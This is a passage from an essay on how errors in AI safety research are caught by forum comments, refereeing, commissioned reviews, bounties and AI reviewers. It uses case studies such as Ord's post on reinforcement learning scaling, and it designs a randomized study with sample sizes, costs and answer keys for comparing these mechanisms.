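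Ord based this mainly on two OpenAI charts of scores on a mathematics test. Giving a model 100 times as much computing power to think with raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Since the slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half the slope for thinking, he concluded that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computing power to match the gain from 100 times as much for thinking.

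A LessWrong commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob found what he called "a subtle mathematical error". Ord had written that the shallow slope fits another finding, that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of computing power as ordinary training does. But suppose a score rises with the logarithm of computing power C. If only a ten-thousandth of that power counts, the score is

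a + b log(C / 10,000) = (a − b log 10,000) + b log C.

The whole line is lower, but its slope is still b. Ord replied that he had meant a loose connection rather than a mathematical claim, and agreed that the explanation wasn't "quite the right shape".

He then suggested a better one. In one published training run, the model's answers had grown steadily longer, so each step took more computing power than the last. The total computing power used therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and 100 times the computing power allowed only ten times as many steps. If scores depend on the logarithm of the number of steps, this would halve the slope. Jacob agreed with the calculation. The exchange exposed a fault in the original argument and also improved on it, which is a better result than critics of forum comments would predict.

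In the same thread, a commenter wrongly corrected Ord. Ord had given a 100-fold and a 10,000-fold increase as an example of a 1:2 ratio in orders of magnitude, and the commenter said the ratio should be 1:3. Ord was right, since the increases are two and four orders of magnitude. Nobody seems to have replied to the comment.

A month after the post, a revised version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* appeared in Oxford's online repository. Ord now says we "may be losing," rather than "may have lost," the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence. A forum commenter had objected to the original sentence, and Ord had admitted that it came across as stronger than he intended. The new version also allows for "another jump or two" in reasoning ability instead of just one, and adds a copy of the OpenAI charts with numbers on the axes. It keeps the sentence that Jacob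 criticized. It has no note of the changes, so someone who reads only this version can't tell that a comment probably prompted one of them.

Nobody had formally reviewed the argument by the following spring. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had asked forum readers whether it should commission one. Its representative also ran the post through several language models and summarised their output as finding "no major errors" but some overconfidence. One automated audit gave the post a C+, or 68 out of 100. The excerpts posted in the thread don't mention the problem with the slope.

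The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a discussion page from April, reports that no independent audit of Ord's calculations existed and asks whether it was too late for one. It also lists newer research that may have changed the situation. The page still describes the charts as having redacted axes, although Ord's revised version, by then five months old, included a chart with relative figures. An evaluator who started from the forum post could have spent time on an objection that Ord had already answered.

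Such an audit might begin with Ord's most striking number, his estimate that reinforcement learning would need a 1,000,000-fold increase to produce a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He took a 1,000-fold increase in thinking, or three orders of magnitude, as equivalent to such a jump, and doubled the three to six. But on the scores he quotes, the ratio of the slopes is 60 to 33, or about 1.8. Multiplying three by 1.8 instead of two gives an increase of roughly 280,000-fold. This isn't an error, since Ord called his figure an educated guess, and his conclusion still holds, though reading a chart slightly differently can change the answer by a factor of more than three.

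### Reviews and comments that stay private

Informal review also catches errors that the public record doesn't show. Hundreds of people read drafts of AI 2027, and any mistakes they caught never reached the public version. Rohin, the commenter who doubted that forum reviews would find much, was giving authors private feedback himself. Open Philanthropy published only some of its reviews of MIRI's work. If private comments on drafts catch many errors, the public record understates how many errors informal review catches, as it does for refereeing.

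Old versions of a paper can show what changed, but they rarely show why, as with the reworded caption in the paper on reading a model's knowledge from its activations.

The planned Alignment journal would make some of this visible. Its founders intend to keep discussion between authors and reviewers confidential, but to publish a short "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper, describing the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers could also post adapted versions of their comments. Authors who can't accept the reviewer abstract can withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes neither. Readers would therefore learn about weaknesses that remain in accepted papers, but not necessarily about errors that the authors fixed, and even less about rejected papers.

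### The cases side by side

The last column of this table gives the step (reading closely, noticing, reporting or acting) that we learn most about from each case.

| What people checked | Who found the error | Time after release | Who had missed it | False alarms | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling theorem | Two readers | About eight weeks | The authors, who blamed numerical error | None known | Noticing |
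| MIRI's paper on delayed feedback | A commissioned expert | Months | The authors, a second expert and an adviser | At least two | Reading closely |
| Method for finding a model's knowledge | An author raised the possibility; other researchers proved it | A month; a year for the proof | Earlier critics had no proof; referees unclear | At least one, about the critics' own experiment | Acting |
| AI 2027 timeline model | A public critic | Two to three months | FutureSearch; most early readers never looked | One, which the critic withdrew | Reading closely |
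| Humanity's Last Exam | Outside auditors and the organisers | Months to a year | Question reviewers and bounty hunters | Probably; experts disagree about some answers | Reading closely |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with AI help | Up to 18 months | Two rounds of mathematicians | A minority of the AI's flags | Noticing |
| False theorem about graph networks | An AI checker and a human reviewer | About four years | Referees | 53 of 316 flags in the audit's sample | Noticing |
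| Formula for best-of-n sampling | Later researchers | Over three years | Referees and people who reused it | None known | Acting |
| METR's curve fit | Unknown | Up to a year | METR and probably users of its code | None known | Unclear |
| Ord's post | A forum commenter | Months at most | The author | One, about a ratio | Acting |
| Debate between worried and sceptical forecasters | Unknown; the only clear error was a typo | Eight weeks at most | The forecaster who made it | Impossible to tell | Unclear |

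In most of these cases, the people who found the error redid some of the work. Readers of the resampling theorem computed a counterexample, the critic of AI 2027 derived the missing equation, and auditors looked up or solved the exam questions. People who gave a general opinion or supplied a few estimates mostly missed the same errors. Redoing the work plausibly helps reviewers find errors, but this sample exaggerates how much it helps, because people write posts about counterexamples and not about a wrong sign that a referee spots on a first reading.

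The recorded times to discovery are biased too, because they exclude errors that nobody has found yet. Suppose each error in a set of posts has a 2 percent chance of being found every month, so the average wait is 50 months. Someone who checks after one year will see that readers have caught 22 percent of the errors, in an average of about six months, and may conclude that the forum catches errors quickly. The long delays for the two conference papers might mean that their errors were harder to find, or only that people have had more years to find them.

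The cases differ most in what happened after someone reported the error. The owners of the two benchmarks had an obvious reason to correct them, since wrong answers distort every score. The resampling theorem received a new proof after its authors conceded the error. Ord accepted an objection but left the disputed sentence in, and the paper on finding a model's knowledge kept its central argument after the refutation. No editor could insist on a change in either of the last two cases, although the second paper had been refereed.

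"None known" in the false-alarms column is weak evidence that there were none. We know about the mistaken objections to MIRI's paper because Open Philanthropy published the reviews and MIRI published a reply. METR may have received a dozen wrong bug reports before the right one and not published them.

The cases in the table are also subject to survivorship bias. The table omits errors that referees caught and authors quietly fixed, so it understates how well refereeing works. It overstates how well comments catch errors because it leaves out flawed posts that nobody read closely.

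## How a fair comparison could be run

A fair comparison has to choose its papers before anyone knows which contain errors. The organisers could ask AI safety researchers to register papers they are about to release, draw a random sample, and keep every sampled paper in the study whatever happens to it. If a forum post gets no comments, the forum scores zero on that post.

Many authors would probably refuse, judging by the response to the ERROR programme's early invitations. The detection rates would then apply only to papers by willing authors, but the comparison would still be fair, because every mechanism would get papers from the same pool.

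### Who reads what

The study should also assign readers to papers at random. Otherwise forum readers will choose the papers that interest them, while referees read the ones they are given.

Suppose there are 96 papers and four mechanisms: refereeing, forum comments, commissioned reviews and a bounty. Four mechanisms make six pairs, so the organisers can assign 16 papers to each pair, and each mechanism receives 48. If every paper went to all four, 48 papers would be enough to give each mechanism the same number. But AI safety is a small field, and the more groups read the same paper, the harder it is to stop them from seeing each other's findings. Debates don't fit this plan, because a debate normally settles one disputed claim instead of producing a list of errors. They could help later, when judges disagree about whether a reported error is real.

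Every reviewer of a paper should get the same frozen version, code, data and deadline. The organisers can set the hours for paid experts, for example by giving three referees eight hours each and a commissioned expert 24. They can set the prize money for a bounty but not the hours people spend trying to win it. The time spent on forum comments is even harder to control, since paying commenters would change the kind of review being tested. The best option is to ask commenters and bounty hunters how long they spent, including those who found nothing.

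Referee reports and forum comments differ in style and format, so judges could easily guess where a claim came from. To prevent this, an assistant could rewrite every claimed error as a plain sentence with a location, such as "Equation 4 drops a minus sign", and get the reviewer to approve the wording. Judges who had not reviewed the paper would then receive the claims from formal and informal review in random order.

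### Three answer keys

The judges also need to know which errors the papers contain. The organisers could plant errors, have experts judge the pooled reports from all the reviewers, or commission a later audit.

Organisers who plant errors know exactly what reviewers should find, but they also control how hard the errors are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, describes planting errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. His first errors were so basic that the AI systems found nearly all of them, and he made later ones harder partly by deleting text. Easy errors raise everyone's score, which does little harm to a comparison. The mix of errors matters more, because wrong sums favour reviewers who redo calculations and missing controls favour reviewers who know the field.

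Planted errors can also turn out not to be errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had one language model insert errors into papers and another filter them, then checked 40 of the errors that passed the filter by hand. They judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. Restoring mistakes that authors or their colleagues had caught in earlier drafts would be more realistic, because researchers really made them. These mistakes would probably be easier to find than average, though, since somebody had already found them.

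Pooled findings include only the natural errors that at least one reviewer reported. They omit errors that everyone missed, so detection rates calculated from the pool are too high. Suppose refereeing finds six errors and comments find four, including two that refereeing also found. The pool contains eight errors, and the rates appear to be 75 and 50 percent. If the papers contain 20 errors, the true rates are 30 and 20 percent. The ratio between the two rates is the same either way, so a pool can show which mechanism found more errors but not what share of all errors either found. Capture-recapture could estimate the number of missed errors, but only if the mechanisms find errors independently.

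Experts also have to decide which of the pooled claims are right, and they don't always agree. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently rated each of 908 criticisms, and they agreed on whether the criticism was correct 85.8 percent of the time. But much of that agreement could be chance, because the scientists rated most criticisms correct. The reported kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.28 implies that they would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less sensitive to this imbalance, which shows almost perfect agreement. Still, a study that counts false alarms depends on judges agreeing about the minority of claims that are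 wrong.

A later audit, in which experts rerun the code and rederive the proofs, should give the most complete answer key for natural errors. It is also the slowest and most expensive method, and auditors can still miss errors, as FrontierMath's second reviewers did. If the auditors see the reviews first, they will tend to confirm the reviewers' findings and overlook the same errors.

The three answer keys have different weaknesses, so a sensible design would use planted errors and pooled findings for every paper and audit a random quarter of the papers. If all three keys rank the review mechanisms in the same order, the result would be fairly convincing. If refereeing does best on planted errors and comments do best on natural ones, the planted errors were probably unrealistic.

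### Planting errors in public posts

Referees who read a manuscript with planted errors in confidence can be told the truth a few weeks later, but a public post with planted errors can reach people who never see the correction. Someone might cite a false result, build on it, or use a flawed safety argument to justify releasing an AI system. The post would also carry a real author's name, and volunteers would spend unpaid time on deliberate mistakes. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers resented being tricked even though the journal had a professional relationship with them.

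The organisers would need consent from both the author and the forum. They could announce that some posts over the next six months will contain planted errors, without saying which, and correct each post after a fixed period. The announcement would probably make readers more suspicious than usual. Knowing about the study made no difference in the trial by Godlee and others, but those reviewers had all agreed to write a report. A warning might have a bigger effect on forum readers, many of whom would otherwise only skim.

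Another option is a closed copy of the forum with a few hundred volunteers. It would keep the false claims away from the public, but it would also exclude strangers who might have the right expertise, and the chance of reaching them is the main argument for public comments. The safest plan is to use planted errors to test refereeing and commissioned reviews, and to compare these with the public mechanisms only on natural errors.

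### How many papers the study needs

The sample size depends on how small a difference the study has to detect. Suppose that refereeing finds 30 percent of errors and comments find 45 percent. The usual standard is a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The average of the two rates is 0.375, so each arm (the set of papers that one mechanism reads) needs

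n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² / 0.15² ≈ 163 errors.

This assumes that finding one error has nothing to do with finding the next. But a referee who skips the appendix will miss every error in it. The intra-class correlation measures how alike the results are for errors in the same paper. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if reviewers always find either all of a paper's errors or none. With m errors per paper and a correlation of ρ, the required number of errors rises by a factor called the design effect:

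design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five errors per paper and a correlation of 0.1, the correction factor is 1.4, so each arm needs 163 × 1.4 = 228 errors, or 46 papers. Ignoring this correction can produce false discoveries. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of planted defects in computer code, reports in its full title that the correction "killed" its result.

| Intra-class correlation | Design effect | Papers per arm |
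|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 72 |

The value of 0.1 is a guess and may be too high for AI reviewers. In tests on astrophysics papers, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that the number of detections per paper varied only 1.04 times as much as it would if each detection were independent. However, the papers all had nearly the same mix of easy and hard errors, which makes them look more alike and can hide some of the correlation.

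For forum comments, a correlation of 0.1 between detections of errors in the same paper is probably too low, because if nobody reads a post closely, all five errors are missed. If readers look closely at three quarters of posts and notice 60 percent of the errors in those, the detection rate is 45 percent and the correlation is 0.27. If both arms had that correlation, each would need 69 papers. A small pilot could estimate the correlation before the organisers decide how many papers to use.

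Doubling the number of planted errors in each paper from five to ten only reduces the number of papers needed from 46 to 31, and a paper with ten planted errors is unlike anything a referee normally sees. Detecting small differences is also impractical, since distinguishing 30 percent from 35 percent would take 386 papers per arm. Four mechanisms allow six possible comparisons, so one of them might look significant by chance. The simplest correction for this would require 71 papers per arm. With only 48 per arm, the organisers should name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

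### What it would cost

The Unjournal's pay rates give a rough idea of the cost. Its advertisement *Management Committee Members* offers $300 to $450 per evaluation project and $57.50 an hour for committee work. Eight hours at that hourly rate would cost $460, close to the top of the range for an evaluation. At about $450 each, three referees would cost about $1,350 per paper, and the organisers could spend the same amount on a commissioned expert or a bounty.

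Judging claims takes less time than finding them. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours in total, or about seven minutes per rating, counting second ratings separately. The papers in that study had an average of 36 criticisms each, so 40 claims per paper is a reasonable assumption.

| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three paid mechanisms | 48 papers each at $1,350 | $194,400 |
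| Planting and checking errors | $450 for each of 96 papers | $43,200 |
| Judging pooled claims | 40 per paper, two judges, seven minutes each | $51,500 |
| Later audit | 24 papers, 40 hours each | $55,200 |
| Total | | $344,300 |

The cost of the audit is the least certain item, because some experiments would take far more than 40 hours to redo. The total leaves out computing costs and the organisers' salaries, and many AI safety researchers would want more than $57.50 an hour. The second item would be smaller if public posts had no planted errors. Raising the number of papers per mechanism from 48 to 72, to allow for a correlation of 0.3, would raise every item by half and bring the total to about $516,000. That is slightly more than the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI after commissioning reviews of its work.

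### Can AI reviewers supply the key?

An AI reviewer can cheaply list a paper's errors for use in scoring other reviews, but a single one may miss many of them. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers and ran the papers through several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93.

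In each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In one case he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would ask whether they had tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but none of the systems flagged that possibility.

Nobody knows how many false alarms the systems raised. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 errors, but the other comments may include real problems in the original papers as well as imaginary ones. Litvak also checked only a sample of the planted errors and of the matches between comments and errors.

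*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested systems on machine-learning papers, which are closer to AI safety. It used 15 recent preprints with 180 planted errors of four types: mathematics, numbers, citations and general issues such as contradictions between sections. It also ran each system on copies without the planted errors to count false alarms. Most systems received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check.

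| System | Instructions | Planted errors found | Share of flags on clean copies judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 81% | 13% |
| Skepthical | Its own | 77% | 4% |
| Claude Code | Long | 73% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 72% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 64% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 51% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 44% | 6% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 34% | 7% |
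| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11% | 4% |

Skepthical is the team's own system, which runs code and reads the cited papers. Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically to review papers found less than 3 percent of the errors.

The choice of model mattered most. With the one-sentence request, the best and worst of the three language models were 53 percentage points apart. The long instructions also raised each system's detection rate by 17 to 40 points, so a study of AI review that didn't report its prompt would be of little use. Those instructions named the four types of error in the test, which a real reviewer would not know in advance. False alarms were concentrated in mathematics, and the judges rejected 67 percent of the mathematical flags on clean machine-learning papers. An AI-written key would therefore be least trustworthy on proofs, although the systems found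 most of the planted mathematical errors.

Nguyen and colleagues got a similar overall rate with a different set of errors. Their best system found 71.6 percent, and six models together found 83.3 percent. The best system found 85 percent of flawed experiments and 83 percent of false claims, but only 47 percent of small edits to formulas and numbers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 with long instructions found 91 percent of the mathematical errors. The kinds of mathematical error planted and the scoring differed between the two tests, so neither 47 nor 91 percent is a general detection rate for mathematical errors.

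Faulty reasoning may be harder to catch. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) reports that its system found 27 percent of the logical errors that Gurevych and a colleague had planted in papers for an earlier benchmark, compared with 21 percent for the strongest alternative tested. The trained version of the system is much smaller than GPT-5.5, so the low rate may partly reflect the model. Companies have released stronger models since all these tests, so current systems may do better.

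### Where human and AI reviewers overlap

If AI and human reviewers found the same errors, an AI-written key would at least treat all the human mechanisms equally. Kim and colleagues compared the published referee reports on their 82 papers with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper.

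One AI reviewer raised 27 percent of a human referee's criticisms, about the same as the 26 percent that another human raised. The three AI reviewers together raised 46 percent. For 83 percent of the human criticisms, at least one AI reviewer commented on the same part of the paper, though often with a different criticism.

When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21 percent of the pairs matched, compared with about 3 percent for two human reviewers. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while human reports averaged nearly nine, which probably explains some of this gap. Another language model judged which criticisms matched, although the researchers corrected for its known error rate.

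About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82 percent of these correct, so AI reviewers can add real findings to a pool. But one of their most common faults was claiming that a paper lacked something it contained. One AI reviewer, for example, said that a study of air pollution had ignored a known bias, although the paper described how it corrected for that bias. An AI-written key would therefore be unreliable on omissions, since it could include false ones and, like Litvak's systems, miss real ones.

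Nguyen and colleagues found a similar split on 70 papers submitted to ICLR or NeurIPS. On average, about seven paragraphs per paper received comments from both human reviewers and the AI systems, another nine from humans only, and nearly 15 from the AI systems only. The true overlap is smaller, because two comments on the same paragraph can be about different problems. Humans wrote 80 percent of the comments about novelty and other questions about the whole paper, but most of the issues those comments raised would not count as errors here.

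### Blind spots in common

The most serious danger is that a reviewer will miss the same errors that the key omits. Suppose a paper has ten errors, and an AI-written key lists seven of them. Another AI system reviews the paper and finds five errors, all on the key. A human referee finds six, of which three are on the key and three are the ones it omits.

| Reviewer | Errors found | True detection rate | Rate according to the key | "False alarms" |
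|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 5 | 50% | 71% | 0 |
| Human referee | 6 | 60% | 43% | 3 |

The human did better, but scoring against the key makes the AI look much better and counts the human's three most valuable findings as mistakes. This could also distort a comparison of human mechanisms, because forum commenters may use AI more or less than referees do.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the same problem in code review. Two reviewers who each miss 30 percent of errors will both miss only 9 percent if their misses are independent, but if they have identical blind spots, both will miss 30 percent and the second adds nothing. The AI systems in Litvak's results were far from independent. At the detection rates in his table, eleven independent systems would all miss the same error only about once in 6,500, but these eleven all missed seven in 100. Some of them were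 the same model with different settings, and some errors were harder than others, but a key built from all eleven would still have left out the errors they all missed.

AI can introduce the same bias when it plants the errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the model writing the errors may favour mistakes that language models easily detect. Using another model to check the judge doesn't solve the problem either. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a second model agreed with all 40 decisions it rechecked, but the paper says this is not verification, because both models could be wrong in the same way. The sample is also small enough that the true disagreement rate could be about 7 percent. A human check in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* was more informative, though it covered only one paper. The person agreed with the AI judges on 127 of 132 decisions, and in all five disagreements the judges had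 credited a reviewer with a detection that the person rejected.

AI systems can still help if they work differently from one another. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical was best at finding citation errors and Claude Code with long instructions was best at finding numerical errors. Their detections on these two types were almost unrelated. The organisers could add such systems' findings to the pool that experts judge, then report each mechanism's detection rate separately for errors that only people found. The auditors should work without seeing the AI lists, so that they have a chance of finding errors the AI systems missed.

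### Who could run it

Two organisations already do much of what this study would need. One is the field's planned journal, now called the Alignment Journal, which has begun inviting submissions of selected papers. According to its latest announcement, it will open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Manuscripts under review will appear on its homepage, and researchers can nominate themselves to review one. The journal could compare these reviewers with those chosen by an editor, which would test one of the main differences between comments and refereeing.

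The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers, according to *An alignment journal features and policies*, so it could also set or record their hours. It expects to show reviewers an AI-written report only after they have submitted their own. This would produce separate lists of human and AI findings for each paper, as long as reviewers hadn't already used a chatbot. The journal doesn't intend to forbid chatbots, so it would have to ask reviewers whether they used one.

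The journal is building an automated check for mistakes that an editor can easily confirm, and may eventually send flagged papers back to their authors before reviewers see them. This would complicate the comparison, because referees would get papers with the easiest errors already removed. If they found 20 percent of the remaining errors while forum readers found 30 percent of the errors in unchecked papers, the referees might still be the better reviewers.

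The bigger obstacle is the journal's small size. Its founders acknowledge that they lack a large user base "to provide statistical power". If the journal received four suitable papers a month, collecting 96 would take two years.

The Unjournal has more experience of paying for reviews, and it publishes its evaluators' reports and ratings with the authors' responses. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, describe a project to have GPT-5 Pro evaluate 59 papers that The Unjournal had already reviewed. They then plan to use papers whose human evaluations aren't yet public, so the model can't have seen those evaluations, and to run trials comparing human reviewers with and without AI help.

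The Alignment Journal summarised very early results, which suggest that the best models' ratings agree with human ratings about as closely as human ratings agree with each other. But two reviewers can give a paper the same score after missing the same error, so the project would also have to check whether the reviewers' individual criticisms match. The project's papers are also in social science, although The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026) asked in April whether The Unjournal should cover more technical AI safety research.

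Together they could supply two of the four mechanisms, with the Alignment Journal providing refereeing and The Unjournal providing commissioned reviews. LessWrong could host the comments, and a funder would have to pay for the bounty. Even if nobody organises a trial, both could make a later comparison possible by keeping the following for every paper:

- the version that reviewers first saw, any automated report that led to changes before then, and all later versions
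- every claimed error, with its location, the date and the person or system that first reported it
- the hours and pay of each reviewer, including those who found nothing, and whether they used AI before reporting
- an independent judgement of each claim, with false alarms recorded as carefully as real errors
- what the author changed, and which report prompted the change
- the same records for papers that the journal rejected or the author withdrew

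Reviewers and authors would have to agree to this at the start, because the Alignment Journal intends to keep their discussions confidential. The journal could give researchers access to the records without publishing them.
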